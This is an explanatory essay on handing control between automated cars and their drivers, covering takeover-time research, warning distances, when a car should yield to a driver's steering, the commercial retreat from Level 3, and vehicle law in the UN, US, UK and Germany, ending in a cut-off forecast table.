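| It issues a takeover request | The driver is wearing headphones and looking at a phone |
| It checks that the driver is ready | The camera mistakes open eyes for attention |
| It releases the steering and pedals | Each side thinks the other is driving, or the steering goes slack in a bend |
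| If nobody responds, it stops the car | It stops in a lane of fast traffic |

Engineers call the last step a minimal risk manoeuvre. SAE's levels require it only from Level 4. But drivers can faint or fall asleep, so a Level 3 car that couldn't stop itself would sometimes have nobody driving it.

During a ten-second request to take over, a car travels 361 metres at 130 km/h and 167 metres at 60 km/h. If the driver doesn't respond and the car then brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, it needs another 217 metres to stop at the higher speed and 46 at the lower. The request must therefore begin 578 metres before the system's limit at 130 km/h, but only 213 metres before it at 60 km/h. A sensor range of 250 metres would be enough only at the lower speed. If the faster car slows by 1 metre per second every second during the request, the total distance needed falls from 578 to about 425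 metres.

Takeover requests suit limits that the system can foresee, such as an exit or gathering fog, but they come too late in an emergency. A map can show the end of a motorway several kilometres ahead, but not a mattress that fell off a van a minute ago. With the same sensors, a car at 130 km/h would reach the mattress about seven seconds after first detecting it, so the car has to brake or steer round it without the driver's help.

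### How long people take to respond

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 experiments with a total of 4,556 participants. It defined takeover time as the interval between the request, or the event that called for action, and the moment the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Across different conditions, the experiments gave 520 average times, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

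That range partly reflects how much time the drivers had. An earlier review by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, covering 25 studies, found that drivers given three seconds took over in 1.14 seconds on average, while those given seven took 3.04 seconds. In the experiment with the longest average, the car gave a 60-second countdown. People tend to use the time they get, so a slow response may only mean that the driver saw no reason to hurry.

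Eriksson and Stanton also ran their own experiment without time pressure for *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017). Twenty-six people rode in a simulated automated car while reading a newspaper or monitoring the system, and took over when the car prompted them. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Those who were reading were slower than those who were monitoring, and their times varied more. The slowest person may not have needed all 25.7 seconds, but the result shows how long a car may have to wait when nothing looks urgent.

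Comparisons within the same experiments show what makes people slower or faster:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
| --- | --- |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s slower |
| Traffic nearby | 0.49 s slower |
| Visual task with both hands free | 0.29 s slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 s faster |

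The difference between the two visual tasks matters for design. A film on the car's own screen leaves the driver's hands free, and the car can switch it off when it issues the takeover request. A driver holding a phone has to put it down before taking the wheel.

The figure for closed eyes understates the danger of sleep, because a volunteer who shuts their eyes in a simulator may be wide awake. It also comes from five or fewer studies. Zhang and colleagues left drowsiness out of their wider analysis because too few experiments had recorded it. They found no consistent effect of age, although groups with a higher average age tended to be a little slower.

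There is conflicting evidence on how traffic affects takeover time. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, which covers 51 studies, associates each step up in traffic volume with takeovers about 11 percent faster. Traffic could plausibly speed up or slow down a takeover, since it makes the situation more urgent but also gives the driver more to look at before acting. Designers can't safely assume that drivers will take over faster on a busy road.

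Nearly all these numbers come from simulators, and only five of the 129 experiments used a real car. Takeovers on real roads look faster. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* calculates an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 cases that four manufacturers recorded. But those were presumably test drivers who were watching the road, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly an owner watching a film would take over.

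### Holding the wheel and driving well

A driver can grab the wheel in two seconds and still not know that a motorcycle is alongside. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* measured two intervals in 540 simulated takeovers. Drivers took 3.12 seconds on average to press the takeover button, with a range of 1.95 to 5.55 seconds. They then took another 3.89 seconds on average to regain control of the car, with a much wider range, from almost zero to 21.2 seconds. Many studies don't measure this second interval, where most of the variation occurred.

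Steadying the car can take longer still. Banks, Shaw and Large, in *Keeping the Driver in the Loop*, cite research in which drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after partial automation handed over. They also cite a finding that most errors happen in the first seconds after a takeover. The car covers a lot of ground in that time:

| Interval | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
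| --- | --- | --- |
| Average takeover, 2.72 s | 45 m | 98 m |
| Ten-second request | 167 m | 361 m |
| Slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, 25.7 s | 428 m | 928 m |
| Steering fully steady, 40 s | 667 m | 1,444 m |

Unsteady steering doesn't necessarily lead to a crash, and a driver can hold a lane adequately long before their steering looks normal. Demanding a 40-second warning for every handover would therefore be unreasonable. The result is a better argument for leaving lane keeping and emergency braking on for a minute after the handover, so that the car can still correct the driver while they readjust to driving.

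How much warning is enough depends on what researchers count as success. One experiment compared warnings of four, six and eight seconds, and drivers given eight seconds did about as well as people who had been driving all along. A review of 11 studies concluded that anything under seven seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver, and another, of 17 studies, concluded that ten seconds appeared adequate. Drivers given longer warnings took over more slowly but drove better, so a carmaker that judged its design only by takeover speed would choose too short a warning.

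Some people also handle the transition worse than others. *Highly automated driving* examined who crashes during a takeover and found that working memory was the main factor in success, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience. Oddly, people who were better at suppressing impulses were more likely to collide. Car dealers don't test these abilities, so a maker has to assume that some buyers will have poor working memory and little experience.

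### Designing for the slowest drivers

A warning timed for the average driver gives the slower half too little time. Suppose that with each of two warning designs, half of all drivers respond within three seconds. Response times usually have a long tail of slow responses, and statisticians often model them with a log-normal distribution. If the standard deviation of the logarithm of response time is 0.3 for the first design and 0.6 for the second, about 30 drivers in a million take longer than ten seconds with the first, compared with about 22,000 in a million with the second. Reporting only the median would hide this difference.

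Published averages don't show how long the slowest drivers take. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individual drivers may have taken much longer than the means suggest, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. Zhang and colleagues found that the average takeover time and its spread rise together, with a correlation of 0.82. A phone that adds 1.33 seconds to the average therefore probably delays the slowest drivers by more.

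Takeover requests can't be designed for the 90th percentile, although engineers often use that standard and it works for the reach of a seat. If 100,000 cars each issue one request a day, drivers receive 36.5 million requests a year. Even if they respond in time to 99.9 percent of them, they miss 36,500. A longer warning reduces that number, but an unconscious driver won't respond to a warning of any length, so the car must be able to handle the situation without the driver.

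### When the driver demands control

Sometimes the driver tries to take control when the car hasn't offered it. Someone asleep in a car that is driving itself at 130 km/h might wake, see brake lights, panic and seize the wheel, even though the car is already slowing down. If the car gives up control immediately, a person who has been awake for only a second will be steering at high speed.

SAE's rule that a Level 3 system disengages as soon as the driver asks is sensible for the alert driver whom Level 3 assumes and dangerous for one who has dozed off. Let *q* be the share of such demands in which the machine really is about to crash, *s* the share of those crashes that the driver would prevent, and *h* the chance that the driver causes a crash when the machine was coping. Releasing control at once is better than refusing if:

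*q* × *s* > (1 − *q*) × *h*

Suppose, using invented figures, that the machine is about to crash in 1 percent of the cases where a driver has just woken (*q*). The driver would prevent 50 percent of those crashes (*s*) but would cause a crash in 2 percent of the other cases (*h*). When a driver is awake and watching the road, the demand is better evidence that something is wrong, so *q* might be 10 percent, *s* 80 percent and *h* only 0.1 percent.

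| Driver's state | Crashes per 1,000 demands if the car lets go | Crashes if it refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Just woken | 25 | 10 |
| Alert and watching | 21 | 100 |

So the car should yield to a pull on the wheel in some cases and resist the same pull in others, depending on its estimate of the driver's state. Estimates based on its camera will sometimes be wrong, which is a reason not to refuse the driver outright. The car could instead wait a few seconds while it slows down and checks that the driver's eyes are on the road, or it could blend the driver's steering with its own. Suppose a driver who is just waking up yanks the wheel 20 degrees while the machine steers straight. If the driver's share of the steering, *a*, starts at 0.2, the car steers 4 degrees. It can then raise *a* to 1 over the next few seconds if the driver's movements make sense.

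If someone with open eyes keeps steering firmly for several seconds, the car should hand over control unless doing so would cause an immediate collision. The captain of the Lion Air 737 kept countering software that was wrong, and a car that could outlast its driver in the same way would be hard to defend.

A person who isn't fit to steer may still have a good reason to want the car to stop, such as smoke in the cabin or a choking child. A stop button lets them make the car stop without letting them steer. The car would still choose where to stop, and it would need to be able to keep going briefly if it was in a tunnel or on a level crossing.

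### The dispute over Level 3

Bryan Reimer would avoid the problem by not building level 3 cars. "There is no need for level 3," Felts quotes him as saying in *'Shift' Podcast Features Bryan Reimer Discussing Move to "Level 3" Automated Vehicles*. On the podcast, Reimer called level 3 the mushy middle, "an engineer's dream and a lawyer's nightmare", because it leaves unclear what the car can do and what the driver is responsible for. Felts adds that his biggest worry is misuse. People already put on make-up and send emails in cars they are supposed to supervise.

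The makers of Level 3 cars have relied on the view that a driver with enough warning can safely take back control. This view has some merit, because a Level 3 driver gets several seconds' notice, and responding to it takes less attention than spending an hour watching a machine that rarely fails. Reimer's objection is strongest where handovers are frequent, or where only the driver's response can prevent a crash. It is much weaker if the car can always stop safely by itself, since a missed request then only causes a delay, but such a car is already close to Level 4.

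Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in May 2022 with a limit of 60 km/h, later raised to 95, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. In the United States it worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph, and drivers paid $2,500 a year on top of the hardware, according to Jacobs's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. The company left it out of the updated S-Class in early 2026, before the argument could be settled, partly because customer demand was weak. auto motor und sport's *Keine Level-3-Autonomie mehr* adds that the old hardware didn't have enough computing power to let the car go even 5 km/h faster.

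BMW followed by dropping Personal Pilot L3, which had been available in the 7 Series for about two years. The system worked only up to 60 km/h, and not in rain, in roadworks or below 3°C. BMWBLOG's *BMW Explains Why It’s Dropping Level 3 Self-Driving Tech* (2026) gives its price in Germany as €5,110, compared with €1,450 for the hands-free Level 2 system that replaced it. BMW said demand was too low for it to make a profit. In November the company was still not offering Level 3 on the 7 Series but was continuing to develop it, according to Padeanu's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026). 快科技's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026) reports that Stellantis has also shelved its Level 3 project, without bringing it to market.

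Reports differ on what Mercedes-Benz will do next. Perez reports in *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* that the company will skip straight to Level 4, some time after 2030. Auto.cz reports that it is still working on a Level 3 system for speeds up to 130 km/h and has set no date. In January, Mercedes's chief executive, Ola Källenius, expected the technology to return in two or three years.

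The companies gave cost, demand and hardware as their reasons, so none of this shows that Level 3 was unsafe. But the commercial failure and the safety problem are connected. A limit of 60 km/h kept the distance the system had to foresee to about 213 metres, but it also made the system useless for most motorway driving. Customers wanted 130 km/h, which nearly triples that distance. Proving that the system is safe also costs money. *BMW streicht Level 3 im 7er zur Modellpflege*, in auto motor und sport, points out that a maker that takes responsibility while its system drives has much more to test and document, and a system with so few uses brings in little money to pay for that work.

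### A car that needs no rescuer

The alternative is a system that never depends on a person in the car to take over. It may still offer the driver control at the end of the motorway, but if the driver doesn't respond, the car takes the exit and parks. Reimer prefers this approach, and Google chose it.

Building a car that can reach safety without the driver is expensive because it must do so even when part of it has failed. If the main computer crashes at 130 km/h, something else must steer and brake for at least the 12 seconds that a gentle stop takes. The car also needs backups for a failed camera or a loss of electrical power. In a Level 3 car, the driver can be the backup, as long as the car can keep going until the driver is ready.

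Stopping also puts other people in danger. A driver who comes up behind a stationary car at 130 km/h, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 147 metres to stop, compared with 45 metres at 60 km/h. Dipped headlights don't reach 147 metres. The Honda driver killed in San Antonio had stopped in the centre lane of a highway at night. In a traffic jam, everyone behind is already moving slowly, so stopping in the lane is a tolerable last resort.

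A well-designed car would therefore try to reach a car park or service area first, then a hard shoulder, and would stop in its lane only if it couldn't safely go on. Each option is harder for a damaged system than the next, since reaching a shoulder may mean crossing two lanes of traffic. If one unplanned stop in 500 led to a crash, the 36,500 unanswered requests in the earlier example would cause 73 crashes a year. Halving either the number of unanswered requests or the crash rate per stop would halve the crashes, so a maker can improve the warning or the stop, whichever is cheaper.

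### Loss of driving skill

Handing control back works only if the person can still drive. People have long worried that automation erodes driving skill, which is plausible, but there is little direct evidence. To prove it, researchers would need to follow one group that used automation for years and another that agreed not to, and few drivers would agree to go without it for that long.

Laboratory work suggests that steering skill lasts well without practice. Ammons and colleagues (1958) trained people for one or eight hours to keep a model aeroplane level and on target, then tested some of them one or two years later. They were worse at first but recovered in about 15 minutes. A driver could regain the skill on a refresher drive on a quiet road, but the finding is much less reassuring when the driver has to take over ten seconds before roadworks.

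Drivers who rely on automation may lose judgement faster than handling skill. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their manual control was mostly intact after years of using automation, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position and dealing with failed instruments. The study compared pilots at a single point in time, so it can't show how good they had been before. If drivers are similar, they would still hold a lane but might be slower to notice a lorry about to pull out. In interviews, some users of Tesla's Autopilot said they felt uneasy or even scared when they had to drive an ordinary car again.

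An owner whose car drives itself only on motorways still gets practice in town every day, so skill should fade slowly at first. As the system covers more roads, owners get less practice for harder takeovers, which is Bainbridge's irony. New drivers may never build up the skill at all. Practising the handover seems to help quickly, since people were a full second faster the second time. A maker could at least have buyers rehearse one before they rely on the system.

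### A checklist for a handover design

Anyone judging such a design, whether as a regulator, an insurer or a buyer, can put these questions to the maker:

- At the system's top speed, does it know of its limits far enough ahead for the full warning and a complete stop?
- Does the request use sound or vibration, and does the car switch off its own film or game?
- How long did the slowest one in a thousand drivers take, in a real car, on their first takeover and with a phone in their hands?
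- Did the tests measure how well people drove for the next 40 seconds, or only how soon they touched the wheel?
- What must the car observe before it lets go, and which aids stay on afterwards?
- If nobody responds, where will the car stop, and can it still get there after its main computer or power supply fails?
- What happens if a driver wakes up and pulls hard on the wheel?
- How often will an ordinary owner practise taking over, and on what roads?

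## Who has the last word in law

Treaties, vehicle regulations and national laws limit how manufacturers may divide authority between the driver and the machine. Nearly all of these rules once assumed that every car had a human driver. Governments have since rewritten them one at a time, so who has the last word now depends on the country, the kind of system and sometimes the driver's record.

### Must a human be able to override?

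The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic binds most of Europe and many other countries. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who is able to control it at all times. Article 13 requires drivers to keep their vehicles under control in all circumstances, so that they can carry out any manoeuvre needed.

By 2013 governments were discussing whether modern driver assistance was compatible with Article 8, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013). Under an amendment that took effect in 2016, a driver assistance system complies if it meets the UN's technical regulations for vehicles, or if the driver can override it or switch it off. A system that meets the UN regulations therefore need not always let the driver override it.

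Article 34bis deals with cars that have no human driver. A vehicle now counts as having a driver while it uses an automated driving system that complies with domestic technical rules, any applicable international ones, and domestic law on how such systems operate. The UK government (2021) explained that this lets countries allow the technology while regulating its safety. According to the UN Treaty Collection, governments received the proposal in January 2021 and had accepted it by January 2022. It took effect in July 2022.

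Under the United Nations text, the article applies only in the country whose rules the system meets. A driverless car that is legal in Germany could therefore count as having no driver once it enters France, unless it also meets French rules.

The convention leaves the details to the UN's technical regulations. Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated lane keeping, the kind of Level 3 system that Mercedes-Benz sold as Drive Pilot. It first allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and since January 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h. The driver can take over by steering or braking, but a pull on the wheel counts only if it exceeds a threshold of force and duration, which must depend partly on whether the driver is attentive. The system may also weaken or ignore the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision.

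The car may therefore legally override a driver who wakes in a panic and yanks the wheel. If a driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the car must start a minimal risk manoeuvre, though normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request began.

Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers driver assistance. It keeps the driver responsible throughout, so the driver must be able to override the system at any time, and the system must check that the driver is still engaged.

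The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted its first regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026), now Regulation 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). It had not yet taken effect in late 2026, and the UK Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected date. The regulation requires a manufacturer to present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, rather than meet a single pass mark. The manufacturer must also show that it manages safety properly as an organisation.

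The forum also prepared a parallel Global Technical Regulation for countries such as the United States that let manufacturers certify their own vehicles. It requires testing in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, then monitoring of vehicles in use, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A country that votes for such a text must consider it for its own law but need not adopt it. The FIA, the international motoring federation, called the new rules the beginning of a framework and not a validation of the technology in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*. That caution is sensible because the value of a safety case depends on its evidence and the people who check it.

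The United States never joined the 1968 convention. Individual states decide whether a car may drive without a human, while federal regulators decide what equipment it must have. One federal standard still requires a foot pedal for the brakes. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping that requirement for vehicles with no manual driving controls, as long as onboard systems do the braking and the vehicle still stops within the existing distances. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles And Withdraws* (2026) points out that a passenger could press a pedal, by accident or on purpose, and interfere with the system. This is a good reason to remove the pedal, but it doesn't apply to a button for requesting a stop somewhere safe.

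### May the machine overrule the driver?

Several laws already require, or will require, machines that act against a driver's wishes. They leave the driver with very different ways out:

| Measure | Can the driver switch it off? | Can the driver push through it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US emergency braking | No, with a few exceptions | The standard does not settle this |
| EU emergency braking | Yes, by a sequence of actions, until the next start | Yes |
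| EU speed assistance | Yes, until the next start | Yes |
| Washington State's limiter for speeding offenders | No | Up to three times a month |
| US impaired-driver detection | Undecided | Undecided |

In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 sets automatic braking requirements for new cars and light trucks. A car must avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 80 km/h on its own, and at up to 100 km/h when the driver also brakes. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* forbids manufacturers from fitting a control that would let the car fall short of these requirements. It makes exceptions for police vehicles and for functions that interfere with the system, such as a towing mode.

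Carmakers asked for a switch to turn off automatic emergency braking. They cited parades, racetracks and kayaks that overhang the windscreen, where a sensor might mistake them for an obstacle. NHTSA replied in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) that a well-designed system would detect the kayak and deactivate itself.

Volkswagen supplied data from more than 30,000 European cars that had a switch for turning off automatic braking. Drivers had used it on less than 0.005 percent of 12 million trips, or fewer than about 600. NHTSA objected that American roads and driving habits differ, and that nobody had shown the European figures applied to them. That is a weak reason to set aside data from so many trips. But the data doesn't help the carmakers much either, because it suggests that banning the switch would inconvenience very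 few drivers.

Banning the switch does not stop a driver from cancelling a single instance of braking by pressing the accelerator. The standard's requirements don't mention this. In the test with a stationary car, the tester releases the accelerator within half a second of the warning, so the test doesn't show what happens if a driver keeps pressing. A maker could apparently let drivers override the braking this way and still pass.

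The standard also limits needless braking, but only in two tests. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind used to cover holes in roadworks. Its automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g of deceleration, or about 2.5 metres per second squared, to any braking by the driver.

Most vehicle makers have until 1 September 2029 to meet NHTSA's automatic emergency braking mandate. On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed moving that deadline to 1 September 2031, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). Small makers would have until 2032. Some coverage, including FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*, presents the change as final, but the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA issues a final rule.

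NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". The agency feared that some cars would fail the standard and become illegal to sell, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*. Two years earlier, the agency had been more confident, citing IIHS tests at 70 km/h in which the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary target every time had risen from 10 to 56 percent in one model year. Both assessments may be right, because the standard also requires cars to handle higher speeds and pedestrians in the dark.

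National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* gives the official estimate that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. If that figure assumes every car on the road complies, a two-year delay would eventually lead to about 720 more deaths, minus the lives carmakers would save without the rule. Carmakers are also challenging the standard in court, but the case was still on hold in spring 2026.

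European law gives the driver more authority over emergency braking, and it also covers speeding. Since July 2024 every new car in the European Union has had to include intelligent speed assistance, which uses road signs or a map to detect when the car is over the limit. Makers can choose whether it alerts the driver with a sound, a vibration or a pedal that pushes back, or slows the car automatically, but the driver must still be able to go faster. This is useful because the system will sometimes misread a sign, but it also lets people keep speeding deliberately.

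Some American states have taken the opposite approach, imposing strict limiters on a few drivers. Since July 2026, Virginia judges have been able to order limiters for drivers convicted of reckless driving at over 100 mph, instead of taking away their licences. From 2029, Washington State will require limiters for some drivers whose licences it has suspended for speeding, and will allow them three overrides a month for emergencies.

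A limiter of this kind relies on evidence that courts gathered long before the car has to act. A conviction for driving at 110 mph doesn't show why someone is accelerating now, but it makes an innocent reason less likely than it would be for an ordinary driver. A suspended driver also gains the right to drive by accepting a limiter, whereas an ordinary driver would give up some freedom.

The most far-reaching American measure is still only an instruction to the regulator, NHTSA. In 2021 Congress told it to require technology in new cars that passively detects an impaired driver, or a blood alcohol level above the legal limit, and then prevents or limits driving. NHTSA asked for comments in January 2024 and missed the November 2024 deadline for a final rule. Congress didn't specify whether a driver could override the technology.

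An invented example shows why that detail matters. Suppose one trip in 200 has a drunk driver, and a detector stops 95 percent of those trips but also one sober trip in 1,000. Over 100,000 trips, it stops 475 drunk drivers and about 100 sober ones. Someone who never drinks and makes 1,000 trips a year would be stranded about once a year. Refusing to start does less harm than braking on a motorway, but it could trap a person fleeing a wildfire. An override button would help that person, but drunk drivers would soon learn to use it too. Because Congress wrote "prevent or limit", NHTSA could let the car move slowly instead of requiring it not to start.

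### How good must the machine be?

The United Kingdom has given the most explicit answer. Under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a minister can authorise a vehicle only if it passes a "self-driving test". To pass, the vehicle must have a feature that its maker intends to drive autonomously and that can do so safely and legally (Lewis Silkin, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). A Statement of Safety Principles will guide the decision on what counts as safe. The statement's aims under the Act are that authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and should make British roads safer than they would otherwise be.

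The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that "careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human drivers. A British driver who falls below it commits careless driving, and one who falls far below it commits dangerous driving. English courts hold even learners to the standard of a competent driver in lawsuits over crashes. The benchmark therefore describes how people should drive, regardless of how the average driver does.

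Meeting the British standard is harder than beating the average driver. The machine in the earlier made-up example crashed less often than the average driver but more often than sober, alert drivers. It would make the roads safer if it replaced drivers at random, but it would fail the British standard if careful and competent drivers do as well as the sober, alert ones.

The Law Commissions, which reviewed the law for the government, offered three possible standards for the machines. They could be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Everyone who responded agreed that the machines should be safer than people in general, but they disagreed on how much safer. When an earlier government proposed the competent and careful driver as the standard, 56 percent of respondents supported it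 and 39 percent opposed it, some because they thought it was too low and others because they thought makers might not reach it.

The draft statement of June 2026 sets the safety standard at equivalence to a competent and careful human driver, although the Act would allow a higher one. The Department for Transport argues that nobody has defined what a higher standard would mean, and that going beyond Regulation 185, which requires safety "at least equivalent" to that of such a driver, would delay the vehicles and their benefits. The argument about delay is reasonable if the vehicles reduce crashes. But the department also cites survey research suggesting that a higher standard could increase public support considerably, so the lower standard might not bring the benefits sooner if people refuse to ride.

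The draft contains ten principles. Among other things, vehicles should obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, deal safely with emergency services and stay within their design limits. They should also not disproportionately increase the risk to any group, so a fleet could not make up for hitting more cyclists by protecting its passengers better.

None of the principles sets a numerical target. The department rejected targets such as a fixed percentage reduction in collisions, because small British trials won't produce enough data and the minister has to decide before a fleet has a driving record. Comparing deaths would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, which supports that decision. Officials will assess how the vehicles behave instead. British driving examiners have helped turn their assessment framework into a set of competencies for automated vehicles. The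 Dutch vehicle authority is considering a comparison with people good enough to enter training as driving examiners.

The weak point is the department's expectation that a fleet of vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will be as safe as those drivers. That inference works fairly well for people, because a person who handles a roundabout sensibly also knows not to drive into wet concrete. But Waymo's cars stopped properly for thousands of ordinary hazards and still drove into closed freeway lanes, a fault an examiner could have missed after riding in one for a week.

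Under one principle, a maker that compares its vehicle with human drivers should use a group that sufficiently represents unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding British drivers in comparable places. This makes crash statistics harder to use as a substitute. Waymo's benchmark covers all drivers in a few American cities, so its 82 percent reduction in injury crashes could not satisfy this principle by itself. The department cites an earlier version of Waymo's results and accepts that they show a fleet doing better than the average driver. It adds that a comparison with an ideal, undistracted driver may come closer to what the Act requires.

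The standard is not yet in use. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026 (CMS, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). The government plans to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026). The full framework is expected in late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote (2026).

In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published twenty rules for automated driving. The commission would allow automated systems only if they were expected to cause less harm than human driving, which it called a positive balance of risks. This standard is closer to requiring a system to beat the average driver than to match a careful one.

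The commission was stricter about control. It required that it always be clear whether the human or the system was responsible for driving, and that the car record this. Designers had to make sudden emergency handovers practically unnecessary and adapt the machine to how people communicate, instead of expecting people to adapt. In an emergency, the car had to reach a safe state without human help. A Level 3 system that depends on its driver to prevent a crash would break at least two of these rules, however good its crash record.

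### Who answers for the result?

The UK Act creates a new legal role, the user-in-charge, for a person who sits where they could drive while an authorised feature drives the car. If the car runs a red light during that time, the user-in-charge commits no offence. The company that obtained the authorisation answers to the regulator, which can fine it or suspend the authorisation. The user is still responsible for matters such as insurance and children's seat belts. Where nobody in the vehicle has to be ready to drive, a licensed operator is responsible for overseeing the journey.

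Under a 2018 Act, the insurer pays for injuries that an automated vehicle causes while driving itself, so victims don't have to wait for the company and the user to settle their dispute. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

The user's immunity ends when the time allowed by a takeover request runs out. The Act requires the request to leave enough time to prepare, and requires the car to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. But once the time is up, the user is legally the driver again, even if they haven't touched the wheel, and they may need another half a minute before they can drive well. The draft safety principles won't close this gap, because they exclude the handover and leave it to other parts of the framework.

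German law has allowed Level 3 driving since 2017. A person who switches on such a system is still legally the driver. They may turn away from the traffic but must stay alert enough to take over without undue delay, either when the system asks them to or when they should realise from obvious circumstances that it can no longer cope. When it drafted the law, the government gave other drivers sounding their horns as an example of such circumstances.

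The second condition is difficult to apply. A driver watching a film with the sound up, as the law permits, may not notice horns until it is too late. If a court later decides that the problem was obvious, it will hold the driver responsible for not paying attention when the law allowed them not to. The condition still has a purpose, since a driver who hears a tyre burst shouldn't wait for a message on the screen. It would be fairer if courts limited it to signs that someone absorbed in a film would notice.

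Compensation for injured people in Germany rarely depends on who had the last word, because the vehicle's keeper is liable for the harm it causes even without being at fault. The 2017 law doubled the limit on this liability to €10 million for deaths and injuries in automated driving. The driver can avoid liability by proving that they weren't at fault. For driverless vehicles, a 2021 law requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor can make these few slow decisions but can't intervene in the last second before a crash.

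American law leaves most such questions to juries. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction where the road ended and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside it.

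In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. The jury set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

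Tesla mainly argued that McGee had authority over the car and had used it, because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had oversold the system, let drivers use it on roads it wasn't designed for and monitored them poorly. McGee testified that he had expected the car to brake if something was in the way.

Both accounts can be true. The software treated the pressure on the pedal as a decision to go faster, but the man was groping for a phone on the floor and had not decided to speed up. Every law that lets a driver override the machine's braking has this problem. The override protects a driver who has information the machine lacks, but it also lets a slip of the foot cancel the braking.

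A single verdict doesn't bind other courts, and two California juries sided with Tesla in Autopilot cases in 2023. The Miami jury could at least divide the blame, which the law on who is driving usually can't do.

Dividing blame depends on knowing what the driver and the system were each doing. In the Florida case, Tesla said it could not find data from the car's computer, so the victims' lawyers hired an expert to recover it. German law requires Level 3 cars to store the time and place whenever control passes between driver and system, the system asks the driver to take over, or the system has a fault. These records would show whether the system had asked the driver to take over, but not whether the driver was ready.

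## Whether and when people should stop driving themselves

Even the strictest driving laws let sober people with a licence drive themselves. Some philosophers and lawyers expect this to end once machines are clearly safer. The legal scholar von Ungern-Sternberg (2020), in *Autonomous Driving*, thought it "very likely" that governments would one day outlaw human driving altogether to remove the risk it poses.

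Such a law need not come at the same time as machines become the better drivers. On city streets in places such as Phoenix and San Francisco, they very probably are already. No fleet yet has a comparable record on freeways, on country roads and in snow, so nobody can yet claim that machines are better almost everywhere. A legal restriction could come before that point if it covered only a city centre, or decades after it if many people couldn't afford the new cars.

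Collecting evidence on a new kind of road need not take long, at least for injuries. If people there had 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, the human rate in Waymo's areas, they would have about 19 over 5 million miles. A fleet that drove there as safely as Waymo's does on city streets would have about 3. Waymo's cars now drive that far in nine days. It takes longer to build a system that can drive on those roads at all, and then to build enough cars to matter.

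### Forecasts and what came of them

Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, collected several forecasts from the years when driverless cars first seemed close. Müller and Gogoll (2020), in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, cite a bolder one from IEEE Spectrum, whose headline gave dates for both the arrival of driverless cars and a ban on manual driving.

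| Forecaster | Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some researchers, 2013–14 | Driverless cars on the market by 2020 | Waymo began its driverless taxi service that year, but nobody could buy such a car |
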